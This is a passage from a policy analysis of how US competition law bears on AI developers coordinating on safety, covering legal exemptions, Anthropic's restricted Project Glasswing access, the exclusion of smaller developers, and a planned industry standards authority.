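Amodei thinks some conversations need a waiver. According to Claims Journal, Lehane told reporters on 15 September that OpenAI sees no need for one to coordinate on safety, and he cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping each other with safety. Both may be right, since they could be thinking of different conversations. Developers can probably tell each other about a jailbreak without a waiver, but they might need one to agree on a limit to how quickly they improve their models.

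The Department of Justice and the FTC can grant a waiver by promising not to sue, but they can't stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing, so a waiver from them would not have prevented *Buist*. For reliable protection, developers need an act of Congress or a procedure that Congress has already created.

### Protection under existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects joint research. Courts must judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages, not triple damages, if it loses. In the example above, the companies would owe $60 million instead of $180 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover two developers that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

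The act protects firms that are "making or performing a contract", so developers with only an informal understanding may not qualify. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in 2026 could have met this requirement. The act also excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of products, so it doesn't cover joint delays. Felstead suggests an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses that respond to a specific danger.

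Since 2004, the act has also covered organisations that develop standards, but only if their procedures are open and balance different interests. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might not qualify if the three companies write all the rules. Even if a body qualifies, its members remain subject to ordinary competition law.

Sharing covered by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't violate competition law. The act covers information about threats to computer systems and ways of defending against them. Developers could plausibly use it to share the IP addresses behind an attack on their servers. It fits less well when a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen, since the danger there isn't to a computer system. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025, so developers have to check that it is still in force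 before they rely on it.

Developers can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it might, or that it won't take a position. A favourable letter is useful evidence that a plan is reasonable, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Developers have to give enough detail for the department to judge the plan, which is easier for an annual joint test than for a response to an emergency.

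A procedure in the Defense Production Act could cover more. The government can invite companies to form a "voluntary agreement" on a matter of national defence, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against competition claims. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that a less restrictive arrangement wouldn't work. An agreement on AI could in principle include a delay, but the government has to start the process, and President Trump opposes a slowdown.

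### The Banks and Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, submitted the most ambitious proposal on 13 July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text appears after an unrelated tribute in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The proposal covers AI that could help create weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control, or improve itself in ways that lead to any of these. It also covers theft of AI by countries such as China, including some forms of distillation.

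The amendment would create two exemptions. The first would let developers exchange information and assistance about these risks in good faith. The second would let them do so to coordinate a delay or another limit on development or release. Before using the second, they would have to notify the attorney general in writing of the specific risk and the proposed limit, but they would not have to wait for approval.

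The second exemption would change the law much more than the first, since it covers the conduct that courts are most likely to condemn. But its wording is open to dispute, because it protects firms that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay without explicitly protecting the delay itself. The notice requirement suggests that the senators meant to protect both, and a court might agree, but developers would want clearer wording before they stopped a billion-dollar project.

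Developers would also have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their exclusive purpose, though the amendment allows an "insubstantial part" of what they share to serve other purposes. A warning about a jailbreak should easily meet this test. A pause could be harder to defend if it also kept the leaders ahead of their rivals, because plaintiffs would say this was its real purpose.

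The safeguards are weaker for delays than for information sharing. The amendment says that the information exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets, but it doesn't say the same about the exemption for delays. It also exempts the notice to the attorney general from disclosure, so customers and smaller developers might not learn about a coordinated delay until well after it began. Felstead's version, with a transparent process and a time limit, would protect them better.

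Ten days after submitting the amendment, the senators introduced a separate bill on the same subject, the CATS Act. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published a statement of support from Google, which welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. So Google wanted legal protection in July, while OpenAI said in September that it didn't need it. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026), as did its House counterpart (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914*, 2026).

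The proposal's place in the defence bill is less certain. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed person who said Congress had added it to the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but the word "sought" in her headline suggests that it may not have lasted. It is also unclear whether the version in the bill included joint delays. The exemption had not become law through the defence bill by late November, when Congress was still working on the bill and hoped to pass it by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

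| Option | Could it cover a joint delay? | Does it protect against private lawsuits? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research act of 1993 | No | Partly: case-by-case test and lower damages | An exception for pauses |
| Cybersecurity sharing act of 2015 | No | Yes, for cyber threats | Coverage of other AI risks |
| Business review letter | Only if the department agrees | No | Binding force |
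| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly | Yes, as a defence | A government willing to start one |
| Banks–Schiff amendment | Yes, though the wording is unclear | Yes, as a defence | Passage by Congress |

The agencies could offer some clarity without Congress. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including the safety zones. Felstead wants new guidelines that either name AI safety research as a safe area or promise to judge it under the rule of reason. A shorter policy statement could provide much of the same clarity, as one did for cybersecurity in 2014. Either would make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve ordinary safety work, but neither would bind a court, and a pacing agreement needs stronger protection.

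### Investors with stakes in several developers

Some of these competitors also own stakes in others. By the end of 2025, Google and Amazon had both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while building their own models. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and had announced an investment in Anthropic. Nvidia had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company that owns part of a rival has slightly less reason to compete with it. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic and a customer worth $100 in profit moved from Gemini to Claude, Google would lose $100 but gain about $10 through its stake. It would also lose less from a pause that let Anthropic catch up.

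In the US, section 7 of the Clayton Act can block even a partial acquisition if it would substantially reduce competition. Another part of the act restricts people from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. A plaintiff could use an investment in one firm by another to explain why the two would want to make an agreement, though the investment doesn't prove that they made one. It could also weaken a research venture's claim that many independent competitors remain, since a developer partly owned by a member of the venture is less independent than it looks.

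An investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic loses money if either has a serious accident, so it has a reason to want each to warn the other. It can press both companies to take part in joint testing without passing secrets between them. But if it asked both to delay a model until the same date, it could turn two separate decisions into the kind of agreement that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids.

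## Who is left out of small-group arrangements

A few developers that coordinate on safety can disadvantage the rest of the industry even if they don't fix prices or delay products. An outsider may miss a warning, lack a tool that its rivals have, face a rule it had no part in writing, or struggle to pay for compliance. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Four kinds of exclusion

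An outsider excluded from a group's information doesn't hear of a flaw it shares with the group's members. The Frontier Model Forum sends its warnings only to members, so Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the Forum, could go on selling a model with a weakness that all six members had fixed. Cohere could even be worse off than if nobody had fixed the weakness. Suppose eight developers have the same flaw and 80 attackers spread evenly among them, ten to each. If six developers fix the flaw and no attacker gives up, the other two face 40 attackers each.

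Exclusion from access means that only members can use a particular tool or model. An outsider may know that its software has flaws but be unable to find them as fast as members can. If members can search their code in a month and an outsider needs a year, the outsider is the easier target for 11 months.

A group can also exclude others from rule-making. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a rival's model clears it. The rule may look neutral, such as a requirement that every developer be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours. OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers, but a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, never could, because it can't recall the copies. The rule might still be a good one, but developers that already keep their models on their own servers would give up nothing by adopting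 it.

Finally, rules can exclude small firms by costing too much to follow. Suppose a standard requires a security team, an outside auditor and a set of tests, which together cost $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. If every developer makes a profit of 10% of revenue before this expense, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.5% of its profit, while one with $200 million would lose half.

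Large developers already have a cost advantage. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explain that training a model costs a lot but each extra use costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. A fixed compliance cost adds to that advantage, even if nobody intended it to.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest case of exclusion from access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement doesn't name them.

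Members could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share information and good practices with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

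Anthropic imposed the restriction because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers got a similar model.

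Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. An organisation could therefore benefit from Glasswing without belonging to it, but only if Anthropic or a partner happened to examine its code.

Madhavi Singh objects to the project on competition grounds in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. She argues that Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while its smaller competitors can't, so their products will be easier to attack when other people eventually get a similar model. She sees CrowdStrike gaining a similar advantage over smaller security firms. Singh notes that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing from the group, and that it was unclear how Anthropic had decided who operates critical infrastructure. She thinks the project could amount to a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, and that exchanging technical information among so many powerful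 companies could itself break the law.

The charge of a joint refusal is the weaker of the two. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, and Anthropic appears to have chosen these on its own. The charge would be much stronger if Google or CrowdStrike had helped decide which of their competitors to keep out, but Singh gives no evidence that they did. But partners who exchange information are clearly acting jointly, and whether that is legal depends on what they exchange.

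Singh also suspects that companies exaggerate danger to justify keeping a model to themselves. She recalls that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, and that the expected large-scale harm didn't follow its release. Anthropic had better evidence for its claim than OpenAI did, because outside maintainers had confirmed real flaws by fixing them. But restricting access can be good marketing even when the model is dangerous.

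Access has widened since April. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members and reported that the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list.

A government then cut off outsiders' access to AI models, which they had feared a company might do. Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that in mid-June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's two newest models. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

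In August, Anthropic began offering customers results from Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have it scan their code and suggest repairs but can't ask it to write an attack. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for direct access to the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price had also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (units of text) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

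| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model | Form of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Direct | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries | Direct, after security checks | Anthropic |
| Mid-June to 30 June | Nobody could use Mythos 5 | Switched off | Observer |
| 21 August | Business customers with an Enterprise plan | Scans and suggested repairs only | Anthropic |
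| 6 October | Security professionals who pass vetting | Three levels of access | Anthropic |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Direct | Anthropic |

Anyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. A small software company excluded in April could apply for access by October. But Anthropic still decides which applicants to approve, and the first partners had a six-month head start.

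### What the outsiders say

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, answered Amodei's call for a slowdown the day after it appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs safety rules but objects to letting a few companies write them for everyone. He calls the leading developers' plan "a cartel by any other name".

Gomez draws a comparison with credit ratings. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated. The Commission later recognised a few more agencies, but these merged with the others, and twenty-five years after the original decision there were only three. Those three went on to give top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. More agencies might not have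 prevented the bad ratings, because a bank that wanted a top rating could have gone to whichever agency was most generous. Gomez's example is therefore better evidence for published entry criteria and independent funding than for a larger number of evaluators.

His other example is a 1985 European exemption from competition law. Car makers had argued that they needed control over who sold and repaired their cars because modern cars were complicated and safety mattered. In 2002, the European Commission replaced the exemption with one that required car makers to give independent garages access to technical information, without having to abandon safety rules for repairs.

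Gomez does not oppose coordination. He said leaders and AI executives at the G7 talks largely agreed that democratic countries should coordinate on standards, Fortune (2026) reported in June. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants the solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. Lawmakers, regulators and some other small technology companies share his worry that a competition waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

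Cohere also has a financial interest in warning about dependence on American suppliers. It supplies models that customers run on their own computers, and it has agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha to serve governments and companies that want to avoid that dependence. After the June shutdown, its chief AI officer reported a "huge number of inbounds" from potential customers. Its co-founder Nick Frosst told Observer that "a company or a country could just decide to turn off access one day", as had just happened in June.

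Frosst makes a similar argument for open-weight models, which users can keep regardless of what the developer or its government later decides. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that nearly every large AI company, including OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter supporting such models about a month after the shutdown. Anthropic was the main exception, though Amodei agreed that open-weight models widen access and strengthen competition. Yet OpenAI and Google are also planning a standards body whose rules could determine which open-weight models are acceptable.

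Meta is a different kind of outsider because it can afford to comply with almost any rule. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, writes that Zuckerberg doesn't want to take part in a joint arrangement to control the supply of AI. Offering Meta membership wouldn't satisfy him if he objects to the arrangement itself.

*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes Amodei's proposal as a cartel of the largest firms, all of them American. It treats Anthropic's request for mandatory outside evaluators as a way to raise rivals' costs, because a burden that a company accepts becomes an advantage once the law imposes it on rivals that can't bear it as easily.

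That is a fair warning about motives, but we can't judge the rule by it. A careful company would also ask for a law that covers its careless rivals, since they could otherwise undercut it. It would be more useful to know how much evaluators cost a small developer and how many faults they find there. If they cost $3 million a year and small developers' models can't do much damage, exempting those developers would remove most of the unfair burden at little risk.

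The strongest public objection from China came from a state newspaper, the Global Times, rather than a developer. According to Alberto, it wrote that the proposal would "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Agreements with China come last in Amodei's plan, so Chinese developers could end up negotiating over rules that American companies had already written.

### Harm to competitors and harm to safety

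An excluded developer may lose money or release an unsafe system, but not always both. If Cohere has no vote on a reporting format, it may have to redo some paperwork, which endangers nobody. But if it never hears of a flaw that lets strangers take over a bank's AI agent, the bank's customers could lose their savings. For an open-weight developer, the danger can be permanent, because people may keep using a faulty copy after the developer fixes the original.

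Excluding a developer can sometimes both hurt it competitively and improve safety. Refusing to give a reckless developer a more efficient training method slows it down. With fewer developers in a race, each may take more care. Vipra and Korinek accept that a concentrated industry might give more weight to the risks it creates, but they warn that if much of the economy relies on one or a few models, the same flaw can cause trouble everywhere at once.

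The best defence of small groups is that some material is too dangerous to spread. Suppose that sharing a finding with an outsider would reduce its chance of an accident by r, and the accident would do harm H. Suppose also that sharing creates a chance l of a leak to an attacker, who would do harm D. Sharing makes the public safer if

r × H > l × D

If sharing an ordinary jailbreak lowers the outsider's risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, and an accident would do 100 units of harm, sharing prevents 3 units of expected harm. A 2% chance of a leak that would do 50 units of harm adds 1, so the group should share the jailbreak. For a description of how a model helped to design a pathogen, an accident or a leak might each do 1,000 units of harm. If sharing it lowers the outsider's risk by only 0.1 percentage points and the chance of a leak is still 2%, sharing prevents 1 unit of expected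 harm and adds 20, so the group should keep it secret.

A member would probably also count the customers it might lose if the outsider's product improved. It could then withhold the jailbreak too and give security as the reason. Outsiders can't easily tell whether security is the real reason, since they don't know what the group is withholding.

Defenders of small groups also argue that unwilling firms would hold out for weaker rules. Even a strict rule may not help much if a member follows its wording but not its intent. The blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. He adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game it too, which makes the risk of gaming a better argument for outside enforcement than for a small membership.

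Neither defence justifies every kind of exclusion. The danger of publishing an attack method is no reason to keep Cohere from voting on a test, and Meta's reluctance is no reason to withhold a warning from its security team. Amodei concedes, in a line thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### The law on membership and standards

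US competition law has long dealt with exclusive clubs. In the 1940s, the Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news. Its by-laws barred members from selling news to non-members. They also required a newspaper that competed with a member to pay a large fee and win a majority vote to join, unless that member consented. Other newspapers could join much more easily.

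In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the AP's by-laws broke the Sherman Act, even though other news agencies existed. The cooperative could still have membership rules, but it couldn't let members keep out an applicant because it competed with them. A group of AI developers could therefore refuse a company whose computers are too easy to break into, but it would run a serious legal risk by letting OpenAI veto xAI, a competitor.

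*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gives groups more freedom. About 100 office supply shops in the north-western United States set up a cooperative to buy goods more cheaply. The cooperative expelled one shop without explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't automatically illegal. Courts should condemn such an expulsion without a full inquiry only in some cases, such as when the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. Otherwise, the excluded firm has to prove that its exclusion harmed competition.

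The Forum's collections of jailbreaks probably aren't essential in this sense, because a developer can find many jailbreaks on its own. Mythos Preview came closer to being essential in April 2026, when Anthropic considered it far better than any public model at finding flaws. Its position has weakened since. Anthropic's November figures show Mythos 5.1 at 61.7% on a cybersecurity test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, though the two companies used different tasks. Refusing to supply an outsider might have been unlawful when there was only one such model, but it is easier to defend when the outsider can go to another supplier.

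The main case on standards is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the dispute over plastic pipes. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 to get their recruits to the meeting and won the vote by 394 to 390. The jury found that they hadn't broken any of the association's rules, but the maker of the plastic pipes still won damages. The Court recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and procedures keep members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

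*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies have modelled their planned standards body on the one that oversees US stockbrokers. Letting every developer apply for membership wouldn't protect rivals if the founders could outvote them on a threshold that suited the founders' own models. The founders would also need to record the technical reasons for the threshold, so that a court could see why a rival's model failed it.

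The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told US competition agencies in 2026 that they should judge a collaboration by whether it is likely to harm consumers, for example through exclusion or reduced output, rather than by whether competitors coordinate at all. Courts take a similar approach in most such cases. Under this standard, competition law only partly protects companies left out of a collaboration. An excluded developer that missed a warning and then had a serious accident could show that its exclusion made the public less safe, but it would still lose its case if enough other companies kept competing for the same customers.

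### What the remedies would cost

Publishing safety methods is the cheapest remedy and reaches everyone, including Chinese and open-weight developers that no American group is likely to admit. It can also help developers excluded by cost. If developing tests accounted for $6 million of the $10 million in the earlier example, and the group published them, the small developer's bill would fall to $4 million, or 2% of its revenue. But developers can train models to pass a published test, and the group has fewer exclusive benefits to attract members. Tests and training methods are more suitable for publication than working attacks.

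If a finding is dangerous only until everyone has fixed the flaw it describes, a group can delay publishing it. In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text, for many of the flaws it had found. Nobody can work out the text from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't been changed. Until then, outsiders learn nothing useful about the flaw, so a developer with the same flaw remains exposed. The group could reduce this risk by privately warning affected outsiders before it publishes. Delay wouldn't make it safe to publish a recipe for a pathogen.

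Objective entry criteria would answer Gomez and Singh's objection that nobody knows how companies qualify. Anthropic could publish its security requirements, give reasons when it rejects an applicant and let another body hear appeals. This would take staff and time, and members could still write criteria that only they can meet. If every applicant needs a $5 million security system, a rule that looks fair excludes small firms that can't afford one. A lower requirement for less sensitive material would help, much as Anthropic's three levels of access now do for security teams.

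If a neutral body controlled access, a competitor would no longer decide who gets it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. Singh points to plans for an AI information sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Such a centre would need money and skilled staff, and would be another place from which secrets could leak. A government body could also lose its own access for political reasons, or cut off access for others, as happened to foreign customers in June.

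The developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by giving outsiders results instead of access, as Anthropic now does with its code scans. A small company that makes hospital software gets its repairs without being able to use the model for an attack. But Anthropic still sets the price and decides which problems the model looks for.

Singh would also use the Justice Department's business review letters to limit what members exchange, how long they keep exclusive access and what they use it for. The department quickly issued several such letters for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. These limits would be a modest burden, and an expiry date for exclusive access would be especially useful because the group would have to justify an extension. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for a full exemption from competition law as a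 ruse, but they too would allow safety talks under a suitable structure.

Seats for outside developers give them a direct say in the rules, but the value of those seats depends on how many votes a decision needs. Suppose three founders and two outsiders each have one vote. If three votes are enough, the founders can ignore the outsiders. If a decision needs four, the two outsiders can block any rule by voting together. They could use that power to stop an unfair standard, but careless developers could just as easily use it to stop a strict one.

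Some of those seats could go to people who don't build models. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. A bank that uses AI agents, or an academic who studies them, has less reason than a rival developer to vote for an easy test. But Cohere would know better than either of them what the test costs a small developer, so the body would still need to hear from firms like it before voting.

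## How a small group's agreement becomes an industry body

Other developers would have less reason to fear a standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic if they expected to get a real say in it later. Some industry bodies start with a few firms and then admit others, while some stay small or fix their rules before new members join. Economists have debated a similar question in trade policy since the early 1990s.

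### Building blocks and stumbling blocks

World trade rules normally require a country to offer all its trading partners the same tariffs. They make an exception for free trade areas, in which a few countries drop nearly all tariffs on each other's goods but keep them for everyone else. In 1991, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who became one of the best-known critics of such agreements, asked whether they were building blocks for worldwide free trade or stumbling blocks to it.

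Suppose Canada charges a 10% tariff on an imported machine that costs $105 from Mexico and $100 from Brazil. With the tariff, the Mexican machine costs $115.50 and the Brazilian one $110, so Canadians buy from Brazil. If Canada then signs an agreement that drops the tariff for Mexico alone, the Mexican machine costs $105 and Canadians buy from Mexico instead. Brazilian exporters want their government to join the agreement. Mexican exporters want to keep Brazil out, because they would lose their new customers if it joined.

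Richard Baldwin, another trade economist, argued that pressure from excluded exporters can make countries join a trade bloc one after another. The European Economic Community began with six countries in 1957, and its successor, the European Union, has 27. But latecomers had to accept rules they hadn't written. When Britain joined in 1973, for example, it had to adopt a farm policy that the original six had designed for themselves.

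The evidence from tariffs is mixed. Nuno Limão found in 2006 that the United States had made smaller worldwide tariff cuts on goods it imported from its preferential partners than on other goods. Two years later, Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas found the opposite in Latin America, where countries that cut tariffs for their partners tended to cut them for outsiders too. They found this in free trade areas, where each country sets its own tariffs on outsiders, but not in customs unions, where members set them jointly.

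A safety certificate could create the same conflict as a tariff. If banks bought AI only from certified developers, Cohere would lose customers and want to join the body that issued the certificates. OpenAI would lose some of those customers once Cohere got in. But unlike the Mexican exporters, OpenAI would also benefit from admitting a competitor, because a more careful Cohere is less likely to have an accident that harms the whole industry. The founders have a selfish reason to admit a newcomer if its extra safety is worth more to them than the sales they lose.

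Outsiders have less reason to join a safety agreement than a trade agreement. Brazil's exporters lose sales when Brazil stays out of a trade agreement, whereas a developer outside a safety agreement can benefit from the members' precautions without taking them itself. A valuable certificate for members would give that developer a reason to join, but the founders would also have more to lose by sharing it.

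The Latin American result suggests that one way to limit this problem is to leave each member free to share its own safety tests and warnings with outsiders. If every member had to agree first, the one with the most to lose could block all sharing with outsiders.

### Five steps from a few firms to an industry

A small group has to take roughly five steps to become an industry body that outsiders could accept:

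1. Draft: a few firms agree on rules that are specific enough for another firm to follow. "Test thoroughly" wouldn't be enough, but a list of dangerous capabilities and a minimum number of testing hours might be.
2. Publish: the founders release the draft before it takes effect, invite objections and answer them. Other developers can then adopt the rules without joining.
3. Set entry criteria: any developer can work out in advance whether it qualifies. If the founders reject it, they explain why and let someone else review the decision.
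4. Share votes: newcomers can help change the rules, including those that the founders wrote before they arrived.
5. Accept enforcement: the founders let an independent person or panel find them in breach and impose a penalty that hurts.

The founders generally give up more at each step. Publishing a draft takes a few weeks and may improve it. Enforcement could delay a model that has cost billions of dollars, so a group could easily stop at the third step and still call itself an industry body.

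The founders could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on the later steps. Their charter could, for instance, end their joint majority after two years or when a fifth developer joins, whichever comes first. They are more likely to accept such a clause before they know which developer will want to join and which founder will first break a rule.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* lists three criteria for membership: developing and deploying frontier models as the Forum defines them, showing a strong commitment to making them safe, and being willing to contribute to joint projects.

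Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, in its first year, bringing it from four members to six. It still had six in June 2026. Non-members at that time included xAI and Nvidia in the United States, Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies didn't want to join or couldn't. The criteria are consistent with either explanation, because a company can't know in advance how much commitment to safety is enough. For example, xAI clearly trains large models, but a member could argue that xAI isn't careful enough, and the company would have no published score to cite in response.

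The Forum has taken the early steps toward becoming an industry body. It published its aims and entry criteria when it launched, and it has since issued guidance that any developer can read. But it does not enforce rules against its founders, and even its agreement on exchanging warnings is voluntary. Meta probably found it easier to join because membership didn't commit the company to much.

Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning another body without the fourth, Microsoft, or the two companies that joined later. So the Forum led to further cooperation, but among fewer firms. 李 reports that the new body would be better able to put standards into practice and could take part directly in testing models. Getting all six companies to accept that would have been harder, especially since Meta, one of the six, opposes it.

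The new body may not solve the problem either. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body in July 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and can enforce them. It operates under a government agency.

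Hassabis wanted the United States to set up an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The organisation could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

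Competitors who praised Hassabis' idea include Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan within five weeks. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance, but they disagreed about how much power the US government should have. Amodei had already written in June that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

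According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), staff from the three companies had been meeting in a working group since July, well before Amodei's September essay. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, and that the idea had grown out of Hassabis's proposal.

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but 李 reports that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight. Stan adds that the draft didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on industry standards before the government got more involved.

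This history weakens the charge that the three companies designed the body to avoid government oversight. By mid-September, Altman had said that he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading developers had to create a safety body even without government support. Still, the founders will write its rules, so it could protect them just as well even if it wasn't their first choice.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. This makes broad agreement difficult. If the White House waits for the whole industry to agree, one large company can delay government oversight indefinitely.

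### What the authority would do

The three companies provisionally call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In 李's account of the September reporting, it would have four main jobs:

- Testing: it would support outside tests of models before release.
- Incident reports: it would set rules for what developers report about safety and security failures.
- Earlier promises: it would specify how developers should carry out commitments they have already made voluntarily.
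- Auditors: it would certify independent auditors and the organisations they work for.

The work on incident reports and auditors would fill gaps left by the White House accord of September 2026. The accord's six signatories voluntarily agreed to hire auditors, but each can choose a different method. Their results would be easier to compare if all six used auditors the authority certified against the same standard.

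The working group hasn't agreed whether the authority should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this, and The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all give it access before release. But the access is voluntary, and the center has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. Some members of the working group doubt the center has enough resources for increasingly complex tests.

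A private authority could pay for more testers, but it might compete with the government centre for the same specialists. If it also certified outside auditors, it would decide which of its own competitors could work. Leaving the tests to those auditors would avoid this conflict of interest, but the auditors' income would then depend on the developers they assess.

The working group has also discussed possible candidates for the authority's senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and had contacted Prabhakar. According to 李, the group had not formally approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer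 have been under consideration.

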